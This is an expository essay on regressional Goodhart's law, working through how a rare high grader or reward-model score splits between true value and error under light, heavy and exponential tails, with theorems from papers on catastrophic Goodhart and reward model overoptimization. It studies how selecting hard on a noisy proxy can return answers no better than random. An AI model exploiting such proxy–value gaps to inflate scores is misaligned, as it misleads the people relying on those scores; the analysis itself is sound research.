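# How a rare high score splits between true value and error when their tails differ

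## The model: a score that is value plus error

Suppose a language model writes a thousand answers to the same question and an automatic grader scores each one. Nearly all the scores fall between −3 and 3, but one answer scores 10. Someone choosing an answer will probably pick that one, and may wonder how much of the 10 is quality and how much is grading error in its favour.

An employer who hires on a test has the same problem, as does a funder who ranks charities by estimated benefit. Statisticians call part of the answer regression to the mean. A candidate with an extreme first measurement tends to get a less extreme second one, because some of the first was luck. AI safety researchers discuss the problem under Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Scott Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* distinguishes four forms of it and calls this one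 "regressional", because selecting on a proxy also selects for the gap between the proxy and the goal. For instance, height correlates with basketball ability, but the best player is only 6′3″, and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be as good. Garrabrant considers this the most benign of the four and advises taking the highest-scoring option anyway, since its value will fall short of its score but should still exceed that of the lower-scoring options.

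Whether that advice holds depends on how two distributions behave far from their centres.

### What a score reveals about value

Write U for the score, V for the value (here, the real quality of the answer) and X for the error, so that

U = V + X.

The letters follow the taxonomy in *New paper* (2018), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Across the thousand answers, V has density f_V and X has density f_X. We also assume that the two are independent, so an answer's quality carries no information about the grader's mistake on it. That is a strong assumption, and real graders probably break it.

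An answer of value v scores exactly u only if its error is u − v. Under independence the joint density of that combination is the product f_V(v) f_X(u − v). Hold u fixed, let v run over all its possible values, and rescale so that the total is 1:

f(v | U = u) = f_V(v) f_X(u − v) / ∫ f_V(w) f_X(u − w) dw.

This is Bayes' rule, with the distribution of value as the prior and the error as measurement noise. The denominator does not depend on v, so the numerator determines the shape of the posterior.

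Selection more often works with a bar: keep everything that scores at least t. An answer of value v then needs an error of t − v or more, and the density becomes

f(v | U ≥ t) ∝ f_V(v) P(X ≥ t − v).

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, use this weight to write down the average value of whatever clears the bar.

The two formulas differ in how their weighting factors change with v. P(X ≥ t − v) never falls as v rises, so it shifts the distribution of value upwards or leaves it unchanged. If value and error are independent, selection above a bar therefore cannot do worse on average than a random pick. Thomas and Kwa (2023) set this result as an exercise in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*. The factor f_X(u − v) can fall as v rises, so an answer that scores exactly 20 can have a lower expected value than one that scores exactly 10.

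### Light, heavy and subexponential tails

The tail function of a variable gives, for each x, the probability that the variable exceeds x. Foss, Korshunov and Zachary (2013), in *An Introduction to Heavy-Tailed and Subexponential Distributions*, call a distribution light-tailed if some decreasing exponential bounds its tail function from above, and heavy-tailed if none does.

The normal distribution is light-tailed. Fewer than 1% of draws at least 4 standard deviations above the mean are also at least 5 above it. The Pareto distribution is heavy-tailed. Its tail function falls like x^(−a), where a is the tail index and a smaller index means a heavier tail. If the tail function is x^(−2), then 64% of the draws above 4 are also above 5, and 64% of those above 40 are also above 50. Scores that pass a high bar therefore spread further above it when the tail is Pareto than when it is normal. With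 an index of 3, the average score above a high bar t is about 1.5t.

Most theorems about heavy tails need slightly more regularity than the bare definition provides. A positive variable is subexponential if, for two independent copies X₁ and X₂,

P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X₁ > x) → 2 as x grows.

The chance that at least one of the two copies exceeds x is also about 2P(X₁ > x). A limit of 2 therefore means that a very large sum is almost always due to one very large term rather than two middling ones. The lognormal distribution, which describes a variable whose logarithm is normal, is a standard example. But for two standard normal variables, the ratio at x = 4 is already about 74, so nearly all the sums above 4 come from pairs in which neither term reaches 4.

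Foss and colleagues call the heavy-tailed distributions that fail this test "distinctly pathological". One example takes only the values 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, each a quarter as likely as the one before, so its tail falls like a power law but in jumps. The definition also applies to errors, which can be negative, but it depends only on their right-hand tail.

### The cheapest way to reach a high score

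The surprisal of a value v is −log f_V(v), and the surprisal of an error x is −log f_X(x), so rarer values and errors have higher surprisal. Multiplying densities adds their surprisals, so the density of v given U = u is proportional to e^(−S), where S is the surprisal of the value v plus the surprisal of the error u − v. The most likely split of a score is the one with the smallest S.

Let both terms have costs that grow like x^k. For a score of 10 the totals are:

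| Cost of a term of size x | Split 5 and 5 | Split 8 and 2 | Split 10 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² (k = 2) | 50 | 68 | 100 |
| x (k = 1) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| √x (k = ½) | 4.47 | 4.24 | 3.16 |

When k is above 1, each further unit in a term reduces its probability density by a larger factor than the last. The next unit is therefore more likely to come from the term that has contributed less so far, and the most likely split is in the middle. When k is below 1, each further unit reduces the density by a smaller factor, so the next unit is more likely to come from the term that is already large. At k = 1 the factor is constant and every split is equally likely.

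Suppose the density of value is proportional to exp(−a·v^k) and the density of error to exp(−b·x^k), with a and b unequal. The most likely split still depends on whether k is above 1. If it is, the most likely ratio of value to error is (b/a)^(1/(k−1)) at every score, so both terms keep a fixed share of the total. For two normal terms, that ratio is the ratio of their variances. If k is 1 or less, the most likely split gives the whole score to the term with the smaller coefficient.

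Thomas and Kwa plot value on one axis and error on the other, with contour lines of equal probability. The line of constant score touches the contours in the middle or at the ends, depending on which way they bend, and the bend reverses at exponent 1. The physicists Frisch and Sornette had the result earlier, in *Extreme deviations and applications* (1997). They write each density as e^(−f) and show that if f is sufficiently convex, all the terms of a large sum come out nearly equal, a pattern they call democratic localisation. For a power-law density, f is proportional to log x, which is concave, and a single term dominates.

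The most likely split is only the peak of a distribution, which can be wide. Foss and colleagues work out the full distribution for two independent terms with the same tail function e^(−x^k), the Weibull family. With k = 2, the fraction of the sum due to one term clusters around a half, with a standard deviation of about 0.05 when the sum is 10 and 0.02 when it is 25. With k = 1, every fraction is equally likely, whatever the sum. With k = ½, the probability concentrates near 0 and 1 as the sum grows, but slowly. Their formula gives about a 31% chance of a fraction between one tenth and nine tenths when the sum is 25, and the chance drops to about 1% only when the sum reaches 400. A limit theorem about heavy tails may therefore be of little use for a score that is merely high.

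*A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (Lehtomaa, 2015) shows that the curvature of the log-density matters more than the heaviness of the tail, so "heavy tails concentrate, light tails share" is only roughly correct. The paper's counterexample compares densities proportional to e^(−x−√x) and e^(−x+√x). The first has the lighter tail, and is light-tailed by the formal definition, yet when two independent draws from it have a huge sum, one draw supplies most of it. Two draws from the second split a huge sum evenly. The small √x term causes this difference by making the negative log-density concave in the first case and convex in the second.

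The negative log of a density can also curve too weakly to determine how a large sum splits. Lehtomaa's example is the gamma density, proportional to x^(a−1)e^(−x), for which the split has the same spread-out distribution at every sum. When a exceeds 1, the negative log of this density is convex, but its curvature falls too fast to meet Frisch and Sornette's extra condition, that x² times the second derivative must grow without limit.

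One term makes up nearly all of a high sum because the selection is on the sum. Klar (2024), in *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions*, instead fixes the smaller of two Weibull terms at a high level. The two terms are then nearly equal, relative to their size, even when k is below 1. Two heavy-tailed quantities that are both already known to be large therefore need not be very unequal.

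Bayesian statisticians found the same two outcomes when they asked what to believe when a measurement contradicts a prior. O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian Heavy-tailed Models and Conflict Resolution*, review fifty years of this work. Models built on normal distributions compromise between the two sources, whereas suitable heavy-tailed models end up rejecting one of them. *Robustness to outliers in location-scale parameter model using log-regularly varying distributions* (2015) states that the source with the lightest tails prevails. If a grader's error is heavy-tailed and quality is light-tailed, a score of 10 is an outlier, and a sensible reader mostly ignores it. Statisticians in this field consider that a virtue because it protects the estimate from a wild observation, but the same arithmetic is bad news for someone who hoped to find an excellent answer by its score.

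### The typical answer, the share and the gain

"How much of the 10 is quality?" can refer to the answer a selector will typically end up with, the share V/U, or the gain, which is the rise in average value from selection, E[V | U ≥ t] − E[V]. People easily switch between these meanings.

If value and error have the same distribution, with a finite mean, then by symmetry the average value of answers that score u is u/2, however heavy the tails are. But the tails affect how the score splits in individual answers. If they fall off like exp(−x²), nearly every answer with a very high score owes about half of it to value. If they fall off like exp(−√x), about half of the answers with a very high score owe almost all of it to value and the other half owe almost all of it to error, so few individual answers are close to the average.

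As the score rises, value can even keep growing while its share of the score shrinks. Suppose the density of value v is proportional to exp(−v⁴) and that of error x to exp(−x²), so that both tails are light but large values are much rarer than large errors. The most likely split of a score u then satisfies 4v³ = 2(u − v). At a score of 18 the value is 2, or 11% of the score. At 255 it is 5, or 2%, and at 2,010 it is 10, or 0.5%. The share falls towards zero while the value grows without limit. Picking the higher score therefore keeps finding better answers, even though a score of 2,010 overstates the value by a factor of about 200.

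Garrabrant's advice should be judged by the gain, so a vanishing share does not by itself count against it. In the example just given, the gain grows slowly but without limit, and the advice is sound. With normal value and exponential error, the gain levels off, and past some point raising the bar adds almost nothing. Kwa and colleagues prove that the gain shrinks back to zero when the error is subexponential and the tail of value is sufficiently lighter. A moderate bar then improves on a random pick, but an extreme one returns answers that are, on average, no better than random.

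## Two light tails: how the excess is shared

Suppose that value and error are both normal with mean zero, and that error has the wider spread: a standard deviation of 2, against 1 for value. For an answer that scores u, the combined cost of a value v and an error u − v (their surprisal, leaving out constants) is

v² / (2 Var(V)) + (u − v)² / (2 Var(X)).

This is quadratic in v, so the value of answers that score u is again normal. Completing the square gives its mean and variance:

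E[V | U = u] = u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)),

Var(V | U = u) = Var(V) · Var(X) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

The variances here are 1 and 4, so value averages a fifth of the score: 2 for answers that score 10, and 20 for answers that score 100. The second formula does not contain u, so the standard deviation of value is about 0.9 at every score. Saumard and Wellner (2017), in *Efron's monotonicity property for measures on R^2*, derive both formulas in a form that also allows value and error to be correlated. If the means are not zero, the average value at a given score is the mean of value plus a fifth of the excess, which is the score minus both means.

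Selecting all scores above a bar, rather than one exact score, changes little. The average value is the same fraction of the score at every score, so the average value above a bar is that fraction of the average score above it. With a bar of 10, the average score above it is about 10.5 and the average value is about 2.1.

A fixed spread of 0.9 matters more for comparing answers than for averages. An answer that scores 12 has an expected value only 0.4 higher than one that scores 10, and is actually better about 62% of the time. An answer that scores 20 is better than one that scores 10 about 94% of the time.

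### Why the split follows variance

Value's standard deviation is half the error's, so splitting the score in proportion to standard deviation would give value a third of it. At a score of 9, value would be 3 and error 6. Each would be three standard deviations above its mean, where its log density is 4.5 below its peak.

A point of value is one standard deviation, but a point of error is only half of one. Moving one point from value to error changes the split from 3 and 6 to 2 and 7. Leaving out constants, this lowers the negative log density of value by 2.5 and raises that of error by 1.625, so the total falls from 9 to 8.125. The total keeps falling until value is 1.8 and error is 7.2, where the next small shift would raise one term as much as it lowers the other.

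At that split, the true value is 1.8 standard deviations above its mean and the error is 3.6 above its own, twice as many. The error's standard deviation is also twice as large, so the error contributes four times as much of the excess as the value does, matching the 4-to-1 ratio of the variances.

Reducing a noisy grader's error therefore quickly increases value's share of the excess. Cutting the standard deviation of the error from 2 to 1 raises that share from 20% to 50%, and cutting it again to ½ raises the share to 80%.

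### Same shape, different widths

The same reasoning works for other light tails. Let the cost of value be (v/a)^k and the cost of error (x/b)^k, with k above 1, so that a and b measure how wide the two distributions are. The cheapest split is the one at which both costs have the same slope:

k·v^(k−1) / a^k = k·x^(k−1) / b^k, and so v/x = (a/b)^(k/(k−1)).

For normal terms k is 2, and so is the exponent. Other values of k give other exponents:

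| k | Exponent k/(k − 1) | Value's share if a/b = ½ | Value's share if a/b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.33 | 28% | 46% |
| 2 | 2 | 20% | 45% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 11% | 42% |
| 1.25 | 5 | 3% | 37% |
| 1.1 | 11 | 0.05% | 24% |

As k grows, the exponent falls towards 1 and the shares approach the ratio of the widths, so value's share in the first case would approach a third. Uniform distributions show why, because if value cannot exceed a and error cannot exceed b, a score close to a + b requires both to be close to their limits.

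Sharing becomes one-sided as the tails approach exponential. At k = 1.25, the slope of a term's negative log density grows only as the fourth root of the term's size, so the term must become 16 times as large before the slope doubles. The wider term starts with the lower slope and makes up nearly the whole score before its slope equals the other's. A 10% difference in width hardly matters for normal terms, but at k = 1.1 it leaves value, if value is the narrower term, with less than a quarter of the score. At k = 1 the slopes are constant, so the formula no longer applies.

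The formula gives the peak of the distribution, and k also determines how closely answers gather around it. Let a be 1 and b be 2, and take answers that score 100. At k = 4 their value is 28.4 with a standard deviation of about 0.009. At k = 2 it is 20 with a standard deviation of 0.6. At k = 1.25 it is 3.0 with a standard deviation of roughly 2.7, so some of these answers have hardly any value and others have twice the typical amount. The standard deviation scales with the score u as u^(1−k/2), so as the score rises it shrinks if k is above 2 and grows if k is below 2. It always grows more slowly than the score, so the share of the score that is value eventually settles. This takes a long time at k = 1.25, where answers that score 1,000 still have a value of about 30, give or take 6.

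### Different shapes

In the earlier example of a value with cost v⁴ and an error with cost x², the slopes are equal when 4v³ = 2(u − v). At a high score v is small next to u, which leaves

v ≈ (u/2)^(1/3).

The approximation is already good at a score of 16, where it gives a value of 2 and the exact figure is 1.9. Doubling the value takes a score eight times as high. Individual answers stay very close to this curve because the log densities of value and error both bend downwards, and that of value does so steeply. At a score of 2,000, the standard deviation of value is about 0.03, so practically every such answer has a value between 9.9 and 10.1. Anyone who knows the shapes of the two distributions can therefore estimate value very accurately from the score, even though nearly all of the score is error.

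For a value with cost v^p and an error with cost x^q, where p is larger than q and q is above 1, the same step gives

v ≈ (q/p)^(1/(p−1)) · u^((q−1)/(p−1)).

*Tail Asymptotics of Light-Tailed Weibull-Like Sums* (Asmussen, Hashorva and colleagues, 2017) presents this as a rule of thumb for two unequal light tails. The exponent of u is between 0 and 1, so the term with the lighter tail keeps growing, but the term with the heavier tail accounts for nearly the whole score in the limit.

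The most likely value can grow too slowly with the score to be useful. If the density of value is proportional to exp(−v²) and that of error to exp(−x^1.1), the most likely value at a high score u is about 0.55·u^0.1, so the score must be 1,024 times as high to double it. The most likely value is about 0.7 at a score of 10, 1.1 at a score of 1,000 and 2.2 at a score of a million.

Swapping the two tail shapes reverses the conclusion. If the density of value is proportional to exp(−v²) and the density of error to exp(−x⁴), the most likely split of a score of 2,000 is about 1,990 points of value and 10 of error.

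At high enough scores, the shapes of the tails determine whether value or error supplies most of the score, whatever their widths, but those scores may be far above the ordinary range. Suppose the error's density is still proportional to exp(−x²), but the value is ten times wider, with density proportional to exp(−(v/10)⁴). Value then accounts for more than 98% of the variance of the scores, and anyone who tested this grader on ordinary answers would find it nearly perfect. Value also supplies 98% of a score of 10, but its share falls to 59% at a score of 100, 16% at 1,000 and 3.6% at 10,000. Testing on ordinary answers measures the widths of the two distributions but gives almost no information about the shapes of their tails.

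### What the theory of sums proves

Finding the most likely split does not prove that high scores concentrate around it. Balkema, Klüppelberg and Resnick proved that they do in *Densities with Gaussian tails* (1993). The paper is not well known. Asmussen and colleagues, who restate its main theorem, found only 27 citations on Google Scholar. They attribute this partly to the title, which readers can easily take to mean that the theorem covers only normal distributions, although it applies much more widely.

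It applies when the cost of each term is convex, when the slope of that cost rises without limit, and when the curvature changes little over a distance of 1/√curvature. Costs of x^k with k above 1 qualify, and so do x·log x and e^x. The density may also contain a slower factor, such as a power of x, which has no effect on the split in the limit. High sums then have a density that depends on one pair of numbers, the pair that adds up to u and has equal slopes. Dividing the joint density of value and error by this density gives the distribution of value at a score of u. In the limit it is a normal curve, centred on the equal-slope split, with variance

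1 / (curvature of value's cost + curvature of error's cost).

When V and X are normal, the curvatures are 1/Var(V) and 1/Var(X). This gives the formula at the start of the section, which is exact at every score for normal terms.

Asmussen and colleagues give a more elementary proof for two terms with the same k, which shows why other splits become negligible. With k = 2, a = 1 and b = 2 again, the exponential factor in the likelihood of a score of 10 is e⁻¹⁰⁰ if value supplies all of it, e⁻²⁵ if error does, and e⁻²⁰ if value supplies 2 and error supplies 8. The all-error split is therefore e⁻⁵ times as likely as the shared one, or less than 1%. At a score of 20, this ratio falls to e⁻²⁰. The number of other splits grows far too slowly to offset such a small factor.

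The sum of two such terms has a tail of the same kind, so we can apply the theorem repeatedly when the error is itself a sum. Suppose a grader has nine independent sources of error, each with the same distribution as value. All ten terms then contribute about equally to a high score, so value makes up about a tenth of it for every k above 1.

In *Light tails*, Broniatowski and Cao (2018) let the number of terms grow together with their average. They start from an earlier result of the same kind: when the average of many identically distributed light-tailed terms is extreme, every term is close to that average with probability approaching 1. They then show that one term, taken alone, follows an exponentially tilted version of its original distribution. Exponential tilting multiplies the weight of each outcome x by e^(λx), then rescales the total to 1.

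Tilting also describes what a high score does to value when there are only two terms. If error is normal, the factor f_X(u − v) in Bayes' rule is, as a function of v, proportional to

e^(uv/Var(X)) · e^(−v²/(2 Var(X))).

Only the first part depends on the score. It is a tilt towards high value with strength u/Var(X), which grows without limit as the score rises. This suggests that value should keep rising with the score whenever its distribution has no upper bound.

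### Value without limit

Kwa and colleagues prove a result of this kind for selection above a bar, as Theorem 6 of their paper. The condition on the error is

P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) → 0 as t grows.

The condition means that, among errors that exceed t, the fraction that also exceed t + 1 becomes negligible as t grows. For a standard normal error, that fraction is about 6% at t = 2 and 0.3% at t = 5. For an exponential error, it is the same at every t, so the condition fails. If the condition holds, and value is independent of error, has a finite mean and has no upper bound, then E[V | U > t] goes to infinity. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had earlier obtained the bounded and normal cases in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

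The proof is short. Choose any level c, and compare the answers with a value below c to those with a value above c + 1. To clear a bar of t, an answer from the low group needs an error of more than t − c. An answer from the high group never needs more than t − c − 1. Among the answers that clear the bar, the ratio of low to high is therefore at most

[P(X > t − c) / P(X > t − c − 1)] · [P(V < c) / P(V > c + 1)].

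The second bracket is a fixed number that may be huge but is finite, because value has no upper bound and some answers exceed c + 1. The first bracket goes to zero by assumption, so the low group disappears from the selection.

The few low answers that remain cannot pull the average down far, because selection favours higher values within the low group too. Their mean value is therefore at least q, the group's mean before selection. The average value above the bar exceeds c once the ratio of low to high answers falls below 1/(c − q). Since c was arbitrary, the average eventually exceeds any level as the bar rises.

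The theorem places no condition on the tail of value, which can be heavy or so light that good answers hardly exist. Suppose the density of value falls off as exp(−e^v) in the upper tail and the density of error falls off as exp(−x²). The most likely value v at a score of u then satisfies e^v = 2(u − v), which gives 2.7 at a score of 10, 7.6 at 1,000 and 14.5 at a million. At high scores it is close to log(2u).

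For the same reason, the theorem gives no useful rate. Suppose that error is standard normal, that one answer in a million has a value above 11, and that the answers below 10 average about zero. The argument then guarantees an average value above 10 once the score threshold reaches 27. But an answer of value 11 would need an error of 16 standard deviations to reach that threshold, and nobody will ever see one. If scores this high do occur, it is because value has a fatter tail than the proof assumes. In a synthetic test with normal error, Kwa and colleagues found that value did rise at attainable scores as they kept the best of more and more draws, up to 65,536.

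*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a forum appendix with an earlier version of the proof, notes that the condition can use any fixed step, not just 1. An error that takes only even values fails the condition with a step of 1, because no error falls between 2 and 4, but it can meet the condition with a step of 2. The appendix also warns that the average may have no limit if the tail of the error falls in large jumps.

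A constructed case shows how that happens. Let the error take only the sizes 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, with the probability of size x proportional to e^(−x²/10), and let value be standard normal. This error has a lighter tail than any exponential. At a bar of 64, nearly every answer that passes has an error of exactly 64 and a value just above zero, and the average value is 0.8. At a bar of 96, an error of 128 is so rare that passing answers are more likely to combine an error of 64 with a value of about 32, so the average value is about 32. At a bar of 128, the average is 0.8 again. As the bar keeps rising, the average value reaches ever higher peaks and returns to 0.8 between them.

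### When a higher score never means a lower value

A limit does not determine how the split changes at finite scores. Bradley Efron proved in 1965 that if true value and error are independent and both have log-concave distributions, the expected true value of an answer that scores exactly u never falls as u rises, and neither does the expected error. The two expectations add up to u, so one extra point of score raises the expected true value by between zero and one point. A distribution is log-concave if the logarithm of its density is concave. This large class includes the normal, logistic and uniform distributions, and the Weibull and gamma families when the shape parameter is at least 1 (Saumard and Wellner, 2014, *Log-Concavity and Strong Log-Concavity*).

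The review contains a short proof. If two answers both score u, the one with more value has less error. If the score rises slightly and the values stay fixed, both errors must grow by the same amount. Because the negative log density of the error is convex, this growth reduces the probability of the answer with less error by a smaller proportion. Each small rise in the score therefore shifts weight from lower values to higher ones.

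This argument uses only the error's density. Saumard and Wellner point out in their later paper that one of the two terms may have any density. True value can therefore be heavy-tailed or have several peaks, and its expected level still won't fall as the score rises, provided the error is log-concave. The same holds for anything that improves with value. If better answers satisfy users more on average, then under the same condition higher-scoring answers do too.

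The result does not extend to quality with several components, each with its own noisy score. According to the 2014 review, a rise in the scores can fail to move the expected quality in even broadly the same direction if the covariance matrices of value and error differ enough. This can happen even when value and error are both normally distributed.

A light tail is not sufficient for Efron's theorem either. Suppose that true value is standard normal and that a grader's error is too, except that one time in a hundred a bug adds 10 points. The error is light-tailed and satisfies the condition of Theorem 6, but its density has a second peak near 10, so it is not log-concave. An answer that scores 5 probably avoided the bug, and its expected value is about 2.5. An answer that scores 6.5 probably got the extra 10 points and must have been poor to score so low even with them, so its expected value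 is about −1.5. The expected value does not return to 2.5 until the score reaches 15, after which it rises without limit, consistent with Theorem 6. Checking only answers that score above 15 would therefore miss the drop in expected value between 5 and 6.5.

Efron's theorem allows the expected true value to stay constant as the score rises. A lower bound on its rate of increase follows from another proof in the 2014 review. Each possible split of the score has a ratio, which is the curvature of error's negative log-density divided by the sum of the curvatures for error and true value. The expected value rises by at least the smallest of these ratios for each point of score. For normal terms, the ratio is Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)) at every split, so the bound is exact. For an exponential error, the negative log-density is linear and has no curvature, so the bound is zero.

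## Exponential tails: the borderline

An exponential error with rate λ exceeds x with probability e^(−λx), for every x above zero. Its mean and standard deviation are both 1/λ. Theorem 6 of Kwa and colleagues does not cover such an error. Under that theorem, average value grows without limit as the bar rises, but with an exponential error it rises only up to a finite limit.

Selection above a bar t weights each value v by P(X ≥ t − v), the chance that the error makes up the difference. For values below the bar, that chance is

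P(X ≥ t − v) = e^(−λ(t − v)) = e^(−λt) · e^(λv).

The factor e^(−λt) is the same for every answer, so it cancels when we rescale the total to 1. What remains is

f(v | U ≥ t) ∝ f_V(v) · e^(λv), for v below t.

This is value's own distribution, exponentially tilted with strength λ. The bar now matters only as the point where the formula stops, because an answer with a value above t passes whatever its error. On the scale of the formula, all such answers together have weight e^(λt) · P(V > t). That is at most the part of E[e^(λV)] that comes from values above t, so it tends to zero if E[e^(λV)] is finite. The distribution of value above the bar then converges to the tilted one, and if E[V e^(λV)] is finite too, the average value converges to

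E[V e^(λV)] / E[e^(λV)].

When the error is exponential with λ = 1, an answer of value 2 is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to pass as an answer of value 0, whether the bar is 10 or 1,000. With a standard normal error, the ratio would be about 4,700 at a bar of 5 and 80 million at a bar of 10. Raising the bar therefore increases the advantage of good answers when the error is normal, but not when it is exponential.

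Any further increase in score therefore comes from error. Answers that pass despite a value below the bar clear it by 1/λ on average, whatever their value. Moving the bar from 10 to 20 raises both the average score and the average error of passing answers by 10. Scores above the bar also contain almost no information about value, so ranking the passing answers by score is hardly better than ordering them at random.

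These conclusions depend only on the error's far right tail. Engelke, Opitz and Wadsworth (2018), in *Extremal dependence of random scale constructions*, call a distribution exponential-tailed with rate λ if P(X > t + x) / P(X > t) tends to e^(−λx) as t grows. An error whose distribution is symmetric around zero and falls off exponentially on both sides qualifies. The tilting limit holds for every exponential-tailed error with rate λ if E[e^(cV)] is finite for some c above λ.

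### Four distributions of value

Let value be normal with mean m and variance s². Multiplying its density by e^(λv) and completing the square gives another normal density, with the same variance and a mean of m + λs². The gain is therefore at most λs². Measured in standard deviations of value, the ceiling is the ratio of value's standard deviation to the error's. With m = 0, s = 1 and λ = 1, selection gives:

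| Bar | Answers that pass | Average score | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% | 3.0 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 8% | 4.0 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 3% | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.007% | 11.0 | 1.00 |

Keeping the top 3% of answers already gives practically the whole gain, so this limit matters at ordinary scores, unlike many limits about tails.

The normal case also covers errors that multiply the value, because taking logarithms turns a product into a sum. As Engelke and colleagues note, a variable is exponential-tailed exactly when its exponential has a power-law tail. Suppose a funder's estimates are off by a factor with tail index 2, and the logarithm of true benefit is normal with standard deviation 1. Then the median true benefit of the charities with the most extreme estimates is at most e², or about 7.4, times the median for all charities, even if those estimates are a million times the ordinary level.

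If value is exponential with a rate μ above λ, the tilted density is proportional to e^(−(μ−λ)v), which is exponential with mean 1/(μ − λ). With μ = 2 and λ = 1, selection raises average value from 0.5 to at most 1. With μ = 1.1, the limit is 10, but average value approaches it much more slowly as the score rises. Answers that score exactly 10 have an average value of 4.2, and the average comes close to 10 only at scores well above 50.

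Swapping the two rates in that last example, so that the error has the slightly lighter tail, reverses the outcome. Average error levels off at 10, and further increases in the score go to value on average. The swap raises average value only from 4.2 to 5.8 at a score of 10, but from 10 to 90 at a score of 100. A small difference in rates thus determines whether the gain in value has a ceiling, and that difference would be hard to detect in data from moderate scores.

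With equal rates, E[e^(λV)] is infinite and the tilting limit does not hold. This is the earlier case k = 1, in which every split of a score u is equally likely, so the average value is u/2 and grows without limit as the score rises. But the gain is unreliable, because one in ten answers that score 100 has a value below 10. An answer that scores 20 has a higher value than one that scores 10 only 75% of the time, and the same is true for scores of 200 and 100.

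Bounded value reaches its ceiling at a finite bar. Let value be uniform on [0, 1]. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove as their Theorem 1 that average value above the bar is then exactly

e^λ/(e^λ − 1) − 1/λ

for every bar of 1 or more. That is about 0.66 for λ = 2 and 0.90 for λ = 10. A fraction (1 − e^(−λ))/λ of all answers clears a bar of 1, which comes to 43% for λ = 2 and 10% for λ = 10.

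Their theorem also states that score and value have zero correlation among the answers that pass. The proof relies on the average score above a bar t being t + 1/λ for answers of every value. At λ = 10, the correlation over all answers is 0.94, so the grader would look excellent in a test on ordinary answers. Within the top 10% of scores, however, its scores don't distinguish good answers from bad ones. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart's law because further selection is useless but harmless.

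They state the theorem in terms of ε, the ratio of the error's standard deviation to the value's, but their conversion to λ uses 1 as the variance of a uniform variable on [0, 1] instead of 1/12. The correct conversion is λ = √12/ε. When the error is small, their formula overstates the distance between the ceiling and a perfect 1 by a factor of 12.

Zero correlation between score and value among the top scores does not by itself imply a ceiling on average value. When value and error are both normal, average value keeps rising, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the correlation also tends to zero, extremely slowly. The correlation falls because scores above the bar lie closer together as the bar rises, while the spread of value at each score stays the same.

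### Convolution-equivalent distributions

Two terms with a tail of e^(−x)/x² look much like two exponential terms, but they split a high score differently. Their distribution belongs to a class that Foss and Korshunov (2007), in *Lower limits and equivalences for convolution tails*, define by three conditions. A distribution on the positive numbers is convolution-equivalent with rate γ if

- E[e^(γX)] is finite,
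- P(X > x + y) / P(X > x) → e^(−γy) for every fixed y, and
- P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X₁ > x) → 2E[e^(γX)] for two independent copies.

When γ = 0, the expectation equals 1 and the class consists of the subexponential distributions. The pure exponential fails the first condition because its density times e^(λx) is constant, so the integral is infinite. Griffin (2013), in *Sample path behavior of a Lévy insurance risk process approaching ruin*, gives tails of the form e^(−αx)/x^p with p > 1 as the typical members.

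For these errors, the tilting limit needs only that value's tail becomes negligible relative to the error's. Chen, Wang and Cheng (2025), in *Asymptotics of higher-order conditional tail moments for convolution-equivalently distributed losses*, prove a lemma on unequal tails which implies that

P(U > t) / P(X > t) → E[e^(λV)].

For each fixed v, the ratio P(X > t − v) / P(X > t) tends to e^(λv), the weight in the tilted distribution. The lemma shows that the total weight also tends to the tilted total. No weight is lost to ever higher values, so the distribution of value converges to the tilted one.

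When error is exponential-tailed, value can have a lighter tail than error and still make up a fixed share of high scores on average. Suppose error is the sum of two independent exponential terms with rate 1, and value is a third independent exponential term with the same rate. Error has the heavier tail, but the three terms contribute equally on average, so value averages a third of the total at every score. This error is exponential-tailed but not convolution-equivalent.

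The average value of passing answers can grow without limit even when the distribution of their value converges. Suppose the error has tail e^(−x)/x² and the value has tail e^(−x)/x^2.5. The fraction of passing answers whose score comes mainly from value falls like 1/√t, but each of them has a value of about t, so their contribution to the average grows like √t. The typical answer's value still follows the tilted distribution. The average stays bounded if the ratio of the value's tail to the error's falls faster than 1/t.

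### When both terms are convolution-equivalent

If value and error have the same convolution-equivalent distribution, one of them supplies nearly all of a sufficiently high score. Tilting, which multiplies a density by an exponential, explains why. At an exact score u, tilting multiplies the value's density by e^(γv) and the error's by e^(γ(u−v)). Their product is multiplied by e^(γu), which does not depend on v, so the distribution of the split does not change. Foss and Korshunov show that tilting a convolution-equivalent distribution by its own rate γ produces a subexponential one, so the two light-tailed terms split a given score exactly as two heavy-tailed terms would. For instance, the tilt turns Lehtomaa's density e^(−x−√x) into e^(−√x).

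This limit can be a poor guide to scores that occur in practice. Chen and colleagues use the inverse Gaussian distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, which is convolution-equivalent with rate ½. If value and error both follow this distribution, the chance that value makes up between 10% and 90% of the score is 60% at a score of 10, 21% at 100 and 2% at 10,000. Only about one pair in 600 scores above 10, and a score of 100 will practically never occur, so at any score someone might see, value and error often both make up at least a tenth of the total.

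The same contrast appears in insurance as two ways an insurer can be ruined. In Griffin's model, ruin occurs once claims exceed premiums by more than the insurer's initial reserve. Under the classical Cramér–Lundberg condition, E[e^(αX)] = 1, where X is the net claims of one period, and many small claims build up to ruin. If that expectation is below 1 and the net claims are convolution-equivalent, ruin from a large reserve requires one jump that uses up nearly the whole reserve.

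For n independent losses with the same convolution-equivalent distribution, Chen and colleagues show that the average of one loss raised to a whole power β, given a total above x, grows like x^β/n. With two losses and β = 2, this is x²/2. Two exponential losses with equal rates would give x²/3, and two losses that each supply half the total would give x²/4. The average loss is about x/2 in all three cases, so higher moments are needed to tell whether one loss supplies most of the total or both share it. If a particular loss is also known to exceed a fixed fraction of x, even 1%, its βth moment grows like x^β, so that loss supplies nearly the whole total.

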